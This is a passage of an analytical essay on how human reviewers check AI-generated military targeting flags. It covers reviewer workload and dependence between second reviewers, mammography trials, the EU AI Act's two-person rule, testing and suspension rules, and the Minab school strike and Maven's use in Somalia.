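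David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the chain of decisions that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. The distinction is fair in principle, but whether AI supports or controls those decisions depends on workload. The software in the example supports the 20 reviewers when it produces 240 flags a day, but at 5,000 a day it has in practice made most of the decisions before they start reviewing, even though the formal rules are the same.

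### Signs that reviewers are rushing

An army might set a minimum review time, for instance by locking the approve button for five minutes, but this would be little proof that reviewers had done a proper check. A reviewer could spend the five minutes on the previous flag's paperwork, or listen to a man's voice repeatedly. Review times are much better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. If even the fastest competent reviewer needs at least 12 minutes for the necessary steps, an approval after two minutes shows that somebody skipped some of them, but an approval after 40 minutes doesn't show that anybody did them.

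The approval rate is more informative when the error rate is known. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and the reviewers approve 990, they have approved at least 90 wrong ones. A problem can show up quite early in one reviewer's record. If errors are spread at random, the chance that 50 flags in a row are all correct at this error rate is about half a percent, so someone who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly approved a mistake. A rejection rate close to 10% is only mildly reassuring, since the reviewer may be rejecting correct flags and approving wrong ones.

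Uniform review times are another bad sign. Reviewing a clear picture of a launcher should take less time than confirming the identity of a man who shares his name with two cousins. If nearly every review lasts between 25 and 35 seconds, or ends just after the button unlocks, the reviewer probably isn't responding to the file's contents. Auditors should also compare review times with the length of the queue. If the average falls from 30 minutes to 12 whenever the backlog doubles, reviewers are checking less carefully because of the backlog.

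The software can log which files a reviewer opened. Someone who approved 200 names but opened the original recordings for only six of them relied on summaries for the other 194. The reasons reviewers give for rejections also show which errors they check for. If they reject a flag only when the person turns out to be a woman, they are checking for one kind of error and missing the rest. If nobody ever presses the "cannot tell" button, that suggests pressing it causes trouble for the reviewer.

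Once reviewers know what the auditors count, some will open files without reading them and reject a few flags to look careful. That is more likely if managers treat signs of cursory review as evidence of laziness. The first thing to check is how many flags each reviewer had to handle, because a reprimand won't help someone who has 86 seconds for a 30-minute job.

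## Second reviewers and the order of judgment

A second reviewer nearly doubles the time a team spends on each flag, and helps only by catching mistakes the first reviewer missed. How many the second reviewer catches depends on how strongly the two tend to miss the same mistakes. If both read the same misleading summary, two reviews may catch no more mistakes than one.

### How dependence weakens a second check

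Nuclear engineers developed a way to quantify the dependence between two tasks more than forty years ago. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) distinguished five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has a formula for each level. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) quotes these formulas from the final handbook of 1983.

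In the table, N is the share of wrong flags that each reviewer would miss working alone.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses a wrong flag that the first missed | Both miss, if N is 10% | Both miss, if N is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 25% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 1.5% | 26% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 2.3% | 29% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 5.5% | 38% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 50% |

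Each formula is a weighted average. At high dependence, the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake half the time and judges independently the other half. If N is 10%, the chance of a second miss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. The second reviewer repeats the mistake one time in 20 at low dependence and one time in seven at moderate dependence.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong flags, the pair will miss more than 5% when their errors are highly dependent. An army that tests its reviewers one at a time and multiplies their miss rates will expect only 1%, because multiplying assumes that the errors are independent.

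The weights are guesses. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for them, and that engineers still use them unchanged although the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park based their estimates on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of steps in the procedure, they estimated dependence at 20% to 100%, compared with 5% for the handbook's low level and 50% for its high level.

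Those estimates are probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 runs, and every listed pair had at least one run in which both steps went wrong. If a step fails five times and the next step also fails in one of those runs, the estimate can't be much below 20%. The students were also carrying out successive steps themselves, not checking a colleague's work. The formulas are useful for seeing how dependence affects a second check, but not for predicting how a particular pair of reviewers will perform.

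An army can measure dependence for itself, by giving two reviewers the same old flags that investigators have since found to be wrong. Rearranged for this purpose, Yang and Park's equation is:

dependence = (share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also missed − N) ÷ (1 − N)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 100 of 200 wrong flags, and 80 of the flags they miss are the same. Dependence is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

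### An analyst, a lawyer and a commander

Engineers using THERP choose a level of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander who read the same summary in the same room within ten minutes are close on all three. If each alone would miss 10% of wrong flags and their judgments were independent, all three would miss the same flag in 0.1% of cases. With high dependence at each step, that rises to about 3%, or thirty times as many.

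Even 3% may be too optimistic. Suppose the summary for the bakery driver who inherited his cousin's phone lists only the phone's 44 calls with known fighters. The analyst confirms the calls, the lawyer confirms that a fighter is a lawful target, and the commander weighs the risk to bystanders. Each does the job properly, but all three approve the driver as a target because the summary leaves out the day the phone changed hands. For this kind of mistake, their errors are completely dependent, even if they never spoke to each other.

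Adding more readers of the same summary soon stops helping. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 wrong flags rested on a false fact that a reviewer could discover by checking the stated reasons. If each reader notices two in three of those, the first catches 20, the second seven more and the third two more. A fourth would catch about one. Three readers therefore let 71 wrong flags through, rather than the 51 expected from multiplying three miss rates of 80%, because none of them can catch the other 70 by checking the stated reasons.

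It is better to give the second reviewer independent evidence, which can expose errors that the summary hides. In the driver's case, a second analyst might receive the sightings of the man without the call log, or the lawyer might review the recordings instead of the summary. The article in The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" for some strikes, which would be much more useful if the second reviewer had to work from independent evidence.

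The first approval can also affect the second review. In a newer NRC method, engineers work out how the failure of one action changes the context for later actions. A file marked "approved by analyst" changes the lawyer's context a good deal, because rejecting the flag now means telling a colleague he was wrong.

### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Breast screening has far better data on second readers than the military does. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany the two must work independently, and a conference or an arbiter may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

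The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI risk scores could determine which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four screening sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

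In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, which is normal practice in that region. Difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

The AI-supported group did better on most measures. The cancer and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from the trial's final results, published in January as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

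| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

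The new arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. At 50 readings an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, this saves about 970 hours of radiologists' time.

The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it produced at most 20% more of these cancers, and the upper end of the interval, 1.18, is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that the change did no serious harm by this measure. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it.

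MASAI doesn't show what a second reader adds, because the software and the number of readers changed together. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In MASAI's control group, two readers found about five per 1,000, so the second reader probably found about one in eleven of those cancers.

This allows a crude estimate of dependence between radiologists. Two readers in the control group missed 26% of cancers. A single reader who found 0.44 fewer per 1,000 would have missed about 33%, and two independent readers with that miss rate would both have missed only 11%. By the equation above, dependence was about 70%, well above THERP's "high". The estimate mixes data from different programmes, so it may be quite inaccurate, but there is good reason to expect a large figure, because a second radiologist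 can't find a tumour that doesn't show on the image. In retrospective studies, only 20% to 30% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had left highly suspicious marks on the previous mammogram.

### Using a score to choose which cases get two readers

The MASAI trial could safely drop most second readings because the software's score separated women with cancer from those without it so well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 2,875 (7%) scored 10, and they had 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 women who scored 7 or less, single readers found six cancers.

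An army adapting this method should assign a second reviewer to flags with known signs of error, such as night images, old data and phones that several relatives share. It should do the same for flags where a mistake would kill many people, even if the risk of error is ordinary. It should not simply choose the highest-scoring flags. A high mammography score means the case is likely to contain what radiologists are looking for, but targeting reviewers are looking for wrong flags, and a high score for resemblance to militants should, if anything, make a wrong flag less likely.

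The Swedish change was defensible because researchers found out what happened to the women afterwards. Biopsies and surgical samples confirmed which recalled women had cancer, and two years of follow-up revealed the cancers that screening had missed. The researchers had also decided that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was three per 1,000 or lower, and they checked the rate after 80,000 women had enrolled.

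Armies rarely have anything comparable. To know whether dropping the second reviewer had let more mistakes through, they would have to investigate a random sample of the flags that a single reviewer approved, including some after the strike. It would be easier to start by randomly assigning old flags with established answers to one reviewer or two and comparing the results. An army that does neither and gives most flags a single reviewer is saving time without knowing how many more mistakes, if any, it lets through.

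MASAI's readers were also unusually well qualified to work alone. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with at least two could do the single readings. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less experienced readers.

### The European two-person rule

European Union law requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, in which software picks people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under the current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

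The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

It also doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed the rules for this class of systems to 2 December 2027. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

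Targeting software will remain outside the Act even then. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reason given in its explanatory notes is that public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The exclusion also covers a civilian product that an army adopts without changing it. The Act could therefore require two people to check a face-matching system's matches in a shopping centre, but it would not require anyone to check them when an army uses the same system in a war.

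An army could still adopt the rule voluntarily, but it would need to tighten the wording. Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic logging of each verification may be enough. Neither the rule nor the recital requires the second person to work without knowing the first one's answer, or to see anything beyond the match, so two officers could comply by looking at the same pair of photographs a minute apart.

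In White and colleagues' experiment, passport officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Two officers with that error rate would both accept 2% of such photographs if their judgments were independent, and 8% if there were high dependence between their judgments. The larger figure is more likely for close lookalikes, since a face that fools one officer will tend to fool another.

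### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer's judgment can also depend on the software. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the suggestion before making up their minds. The West Point cadets answered first and did better, though the order wasn't the only difference between the tests. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, having people answer first was one of several designs that together partly reduced the harm from wrong advice.

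Medical programmes have tried both orders. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. In MASAI, radiologists knew the risk score from the start but read each image once before seeing the software's marks.

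Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's score. They expected radiologists to search harder when they knew cancer was likely in a group of images, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. False positives didn't increase. The radiologists also often overruled the software. Their instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 189 of those 490 women.

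Targeting staff could get the same benefit without seeing the individual's score. A high score, such as 87, gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking. Staff could instead be told the error rate for similar images, since knowing that three in ten flags from night images are wrong gives them a reason to look harder.

The reviewer would first receive the name and the evidence that the software didn't use, decide whether the man is a fighter, and record an answer with reasons. The reviewer would see the score and the facts behind it only after that. The reviewer could then freely change a "yes" to a "no", but would need to name a new fact other than the score to change a "no" or "cannot tell" to a "yes". Comparing the first and final answers would show how many approvals depended on the software's answer.

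This works badly when there is no separate evidence, because an honest reviewer's first answer for most names will then be "cannot tell". The reviewer also can't be completely blind, because receiving a file means that the software flagged someone. An army could mix in files on people the software didn't flag, as long as approving one of those files could never lead to an attack.

Independent judgments produce more disagreements, which someone has to settle. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of two radiologists with AI on 275,900 mammograms. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, although the radiologists' workload fell by at least 30%.

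### What each arrangement costs

The invented example below compares six ways of reviewing 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong. A full review takes 30 minutes. A single reviewer catches half the wrong flags and rejects 5% of the right ones, and any reviewer can stop a flag by rejecting it.

| Arrangement | Hours | Wrong flags approved | Right flags lost | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who sees the score first | 500 | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
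| One reviewer, who decides before seeing the score | 550 | 40 | 72 | 4.6% |
| An informed second reviewer with the same file | 950 | 38 | 66 | 4.3% |
| A blind second reviewer with different evidence | 1,000 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| A blind second reviewer for the 200 riskiest flags only | 600 | 36 | 51 | 4.0% |
| A person assigned to argue against each approved flag | 800 | 30 | 130 | 3.8% |

The calculation assumes that deciding first takes three extra minutes, raises the catch rate to 60% and raises false rejections to 8%. It also assumes high dependence for the informed second reviewer and low dependence for the blind one. The 200 riskiest flags are the night and bad-weather images from the earlier example, which contain 60 of the 100 errors.

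A second reviewer who works blind takes slightly more work than an informed one. If second reviewers receive only the flags that the first approved, they can infer the first verdict, so keeping it hidden requires them to read all 1,000. For the team of 20 that could review 240 flags a day, reading every flag twice cuts the limit to 120.

Assigning a second reader only to the risky flags catches the most errors per hour here. The first 100 hours of second reading catch 14 wrong flags, and the next 400 hours, spent on clear daylight images, catch about ten more. This approach requires the army to know where its errors cluster. A unit reviewing scored names often won't know, and would do better to have two people read every name until it finds a pattern.

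The assigned objector is the least certain row in the table, because the table assumes that objections stop 40% of the remaining wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, at 20 minutes each. The idea is familiar to Israeli military intelligence, which has had a department for challenging its own assessments since the surprise attack of 1973. An objector could block many right flags, since a capable person can find an innocent explanation for almost any call log. Objecting could also become a ritual that everyone expects the objector to lose. The job is more useful if the objector has to name the most likely way the flag could be wrong and say what evidence would settle it. Nobody should approve the flag until someone has looked for that evidence.

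All these figures assume that one rejection is enough to block a flag. If one approval were enough to pass it, two independent reviewers would let through 75 of the 100 wrong flags, compared with 50 for a single reviewer. A commander who sends only the rejected flags for a second opinion is using this one-approval rule, even if the written procedure is different.

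## Checking reviewers in service and suspending a failing system

Reviewers who passed their tests before a war can get worse during it, as the queue grows and the software changes. An army will notice only if it keeps measuring the share of errors they catch while they work. Airports already do this with baggage screeners.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports use a method called threat image projection, which inserts fake threats into the X-ray images a screener checks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out how it works in Europe. The X-ray machine either adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag or shows a complete image of a bag that isn't there. The screener gets no warning. Afterwards, the machine notifies the screener whether they caught the fake and shows it again. It also notifies them if they raise an alarm when it has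 projected nothing, so staff know to search the bag.

Screeners log in under their own identifiers, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months, so an airport can see who misses the most fake images and give them more training. The national authority has to check that the images are realistic and the library is up to date, because a screener can recognise an old image from memory without detecting the threat in it.

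*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* also limits continuous viewing. Screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. At this rate, six hours of reviewing would take almost nine hours. The rule would suit someone checking a stream of yellow boxes on drone video better than someone who spends half an hour on one man's file, moving between recordings, maps and phone calls. For reviewing files, the army would have to measure how the catch rate changes over a shift and set its own limit.

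### Why the approval rate is not enough

The approval rate is much easier to collect than the catch rate, but teams with very different catch rates can have the same approval rate. In this invented example, each team receives 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and approves 900.

| Team | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Catch rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90% | 1.1% |
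| B | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5.6% |
| C | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |

Team C could be rejecting flags at random. When one flag in ten is wrong, the share of flags rejected equals 0.1 × catch rate + 0.9 × false rejection rate. A manager who knows only that share can't work out either rate. Working them out requires knowing which flags were wrong, and test cases with known answers provide that information.

### Test cases that cannot lead to a strike

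An army shouldn't mix test cases into its live queue, because a reviewer's approval of a fake target could start an attack on a real person. The army would need software to remove approved tests before they reached the people planning strikes, and a single fault in that software could kill someone. Testing baggage screeners with fake guns doesn't carry this risk, since a screener who misses one lets a bag without a gun onto an aircraft.

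One safe way to check reviewers is to replay old flags for them on a separate copy of the system that has no connection to weapons. This takes few resources, but reviewers know they are being tested and will probably be more careful than usual.

A sealed queue is more realistic. A team works a whole shift on old files at its normal screens and learns only afterwards that none of them was live. The approve button is not connected to the strike system, and the file numbers match no record there, so an accidental connection would still not produce a target. The reviewers also need copies of the other databases as they stood on the original date, or their first search will reveal that the file is old. Another team has to cover the live queue during the test. Reviewers must treat every shift as live, because people could die if they wrongly assume that a live shift is a test.

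The wrong flags in the test should resemble the software's current mistakes. If they were all on women, an officer who only listened for a man's voice would catch every one. The test also needs correct flags, or an officer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. The share of wrong flags should be close to the share in actual use, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

### How many test cases are enough

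Suppose a team misses 5% of wrong flags. Its chance of catching all n wrong flags is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. If a team catches 59 out of 59, the army can therefore say with 95% confidence that the team's miss rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 wrong flags without a miss. The first column below is for the earlier example, in which keeping the remaining error under 1% required a catch rate of 91%.

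| Misses in the test | Wrong flags needed to show a miss rate below 9% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 51 | 93 | 473 |

Before the test starts, the army has to choose how many cases to include and how many misses to allow. If managers keep adding cases until the team passes, the 95% no longer holds.

Good teams will sometimes fail the test. A team that misses only 1% of wrong flags in the long run has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. A failure means the team hasn't been shown to be good enough, but it doesn't prove the team is bad.

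If one file in ten is wrong, a test with 59 wrong flags needs 590 files. At 30 minutes each, the team of 20 would need about two and a half days to review them. The test with 299 wrong flags would take more than 12 days, so an army would have to run it only occasionally or spread it over several months.

Testing one person to the same standard is impractical. A reviewer who handles 12 files a shift would see just over one wrong flag per sealed shift, and would need about 49 such shifts to see 59 wrong flags. Individual results can still expose very poor reviewing quickly. Someone who normally catches 80% of wrong flags would miss five in a row by chance about once in 3,000 runs of five, so a supervisor who sees five straight misses should investigate.

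### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may also get worse at judging targets because the software does so much of the judging. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

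Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. After its introduction, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had probably learned to search unaided.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have contributed to the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The finding is a good reason to look for skill loss in targeting staff, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to what to expect there.

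An army can check its reviewers every few months by giving them some old cases without the software's flag, score or summary. Regular unaided work might also maintain their skill. If analysts can no longer build a target file by hand, a commander will find it very hard to switch off a failing system.

### Recording and reporting real mistakes

Test cases contain only the mistakes that somebody already knows about. To learn about new ones, an army has to record enough about each live flag to reconstruct the decision later:

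- the software version, threshold and score, and the age of the data behind the flag;
- what the reviewer opened, what evidence the software had not used, and how long the review took;
- the reviewer's first answer, final answer and reasons, and who else approved;
- what investigators later found, what evidence they had, and how sure they were;
- for a wrong flag that someone stopped, which fact exposed it.

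The fourth item is the hardest to fill in, and outsiders can seldom check it. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 US Africa Command (AFRICOM) stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. The command may still produce them internally, but outsiders cannot compare them with local accounts.

People also leave out of records what they are afraid to admit. The aviation industry learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier and reported it to their company, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

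In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the regulator learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

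A reporting system for targeting could work in much the same way. A reviewer who realises an approval was wrong should be able to report it to an office outside the strike command. If the attack hasn't happened yet, the first use of the report should be to stop it. The protection for reviewers who report couldn't extend to suspected war crimes, which states have a duty to investigate. This would leave the most serious mistakes outside the system, but an army can learn a lot from near misses, which are likely to be much more common.

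### When the system has to stop

The federal rule 10 CFR 50.36 requires an American nuclear plant's licence to include "limiting conditions for operation", which set the lowest equipment performance needed for safe running. If the plant no longer meets one, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy already written into the licence, so the operator doesn't have to decide during a breakdown whether the fault is bad enough to stop for. A typical licence requires the operator to begin an orderly shutdown if one of two emergency diesel generators fails and isn't repaired within 72 hours.

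Skipping a required test generally counts as not meeting the condition, except during a limited grace period. Without that rule, an operator could keep using the system by not looking for faults.

Comparable conditions for targeting software might look like this. The 30-day figure is a starting point, and each army would have to justify its own.

| What happens | What stops | What must happen before a restart |
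|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests put the catch rate below what the error limit requires | Approvals of that kind of flag | More training or a smaller queue, then a passed test |
| Nobody has completed a test in 30 days | The same | A passed test |
| The model, threshold or data source changes | Flags from the changed system | A fresh check of its error rate |
| The army moves the software to a new theatre or a new kind of target | All flags of that kind or from that theatre | A local check, and a test using local mistakes |
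| The source of independent evidence fails | Approvals that depend on it | The source returns, or another replaces it |
| A reviewed strike hits the wrong person or place | Similar flags, and planned strikes based on the same data | Investigators find the cause and search for other cases of it |

A strict rule on updates could keep software permanently suspended, because developers change it so often. They can reduce the delay by running the old and new versions on the same stored data. If the new version adds only 40 flags to a list of 1,000, analysts can investigate those 40 properly without starting again. They should also examine the flags that disappeared, since a change that removes real targets may affect the error rate among the remaining flags.

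A commander could reasonably object that shutting down a reactor makes it safer, while suspending targeting software may leave a missile launcher undiscovered. The suspension should therefore be as narrow as the fault allows. If the fault is in identifying named people, the software can still be used to find launchers. Flags in the suspended category can also still guide surveillance. A named senior officer could lift a suspension in writing, for one day and one class of target. Thirty such exceptions in a row would show an auditor that the rule has stopped working.

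### What investigators found at Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen when none of these conditions stops a strike on a doubtful target. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so the account below relies on officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

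In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. According to TRT World's account of that report, officers at US Central Command appeared to have built the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information. It was still unclear why nobody had verified the information.

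Livingstone (2026) notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Bloomberg published the fullest account of the internal review in September. Erfan (2026) relays from that account, in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, that a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings. The analyst's missed note dated from 2019 and never reached the main military intelligence database.

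There were later chances to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that there were repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again, and that bypassing them contributed directly to the strike. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, Erfan writes, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site beforehand. Such a specialist could have been the second reviewer with different evidence.

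The role of AI is less certain. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. If so, the mistake was already in the records, and Maven could have recommended the school while working as its developers intended. Nothing in the reported findings suggests that image-recognition software misidentified the playground as a base.

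The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected it to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, and the company had never built the software to do it. An ordinary test of wrong flags could miss this form of automation bias, so reviewers need a written list of the checks the software does not make.

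The school should have been one of the easier mistakes to catch. It was a fixed building, and the evidence had been visible from above for years. If checking a recent image of each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets took ten minutes, the whole list would take about 167 hours, or one day for 28 people. An army planning an opening attack can do most of that work before the war and, shortly before launch, recheck buildings whose use might have changed.

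Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is persuasive on the reported facts, because the necessary image existed and an analyst had already understood it. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

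These changes are sensible, particularly the refresh. But Maven can't correct the authoritative database, so the next analyst who spots a playground still needs a way to get the record changed. The new warnings could also make staff more likely to assume that a target without one is safe. Nobody has published how many outdated records the new check catches. Until Central Command measures that, its reviewers should work as if the check catches none.

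### Maven in Somalia

The Minab investigation traced one mistake back through the system. In a November 2026 study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, Shabibi tried to measure Maven's effect across many strikes. The study compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

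| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians went from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

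In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed an earlier requirement for near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, so the surge had begun months before Maven arrived.

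When Amnesty challenged the American claim of zero civilian casualties, AFRICOM rejected all of Amnesty's findings (The Intercept, 2019). Looser rules may have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

Shabibi acknowledges the other factors, and the comparison can't show that Maven caused the deaths. It does weaken the claim that the software protected civilians, though Maven could have made each strike somewhat more accurate while looser rules made strikes more dangerous. Separating these effects would require comparing similar strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven.

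The study's early accuracy figures are more useful for setting suspension rules. According to the study, which cites Katrina Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures aren't specific to Somalia, and developers had trained the models on drone footage from there. But they are a strong reason to suspend a system and measure its accuracy again whenever it moves to a new theatre.

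### Who gets the blame

In the 2019 strike near Barisha, which killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, the ground commander attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Until then, anyone outside the military who asked why the helicopters fired would have had reason to question only the commander's judgment, not the detection that prompted it.

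The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the institution behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that the system had sent a signal to close it, so the operators believed it was shut. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

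A reviewer with 20 seconds and no independent evidence is in a similar position. The reviewer's signature on the approval is easy to find, while the record of the decision to lower the threshold or halve the staff may be in another office's files. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but that doesn't explain why the person had a file describing a school as a military facility.

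Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. A reviewer who had half an hour and the recent images but approved the strike without opening them bears real responsibility. An investigator can tell the cases apart by establishing what each person knew, how much time they had and whether they could have refused.

Blaming the machine can also shield people from responsibility. According to the headline of Erfan's article, the Pentagon blamed AI for the Minab strike, but the article also describes an outdated database, staff cuts and a rushed campaign, along with the reliance on Maven. People made the decisions behind all of these, most of them long before anyone had to approve the target.

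## Which civil safety rules carry over to targeting

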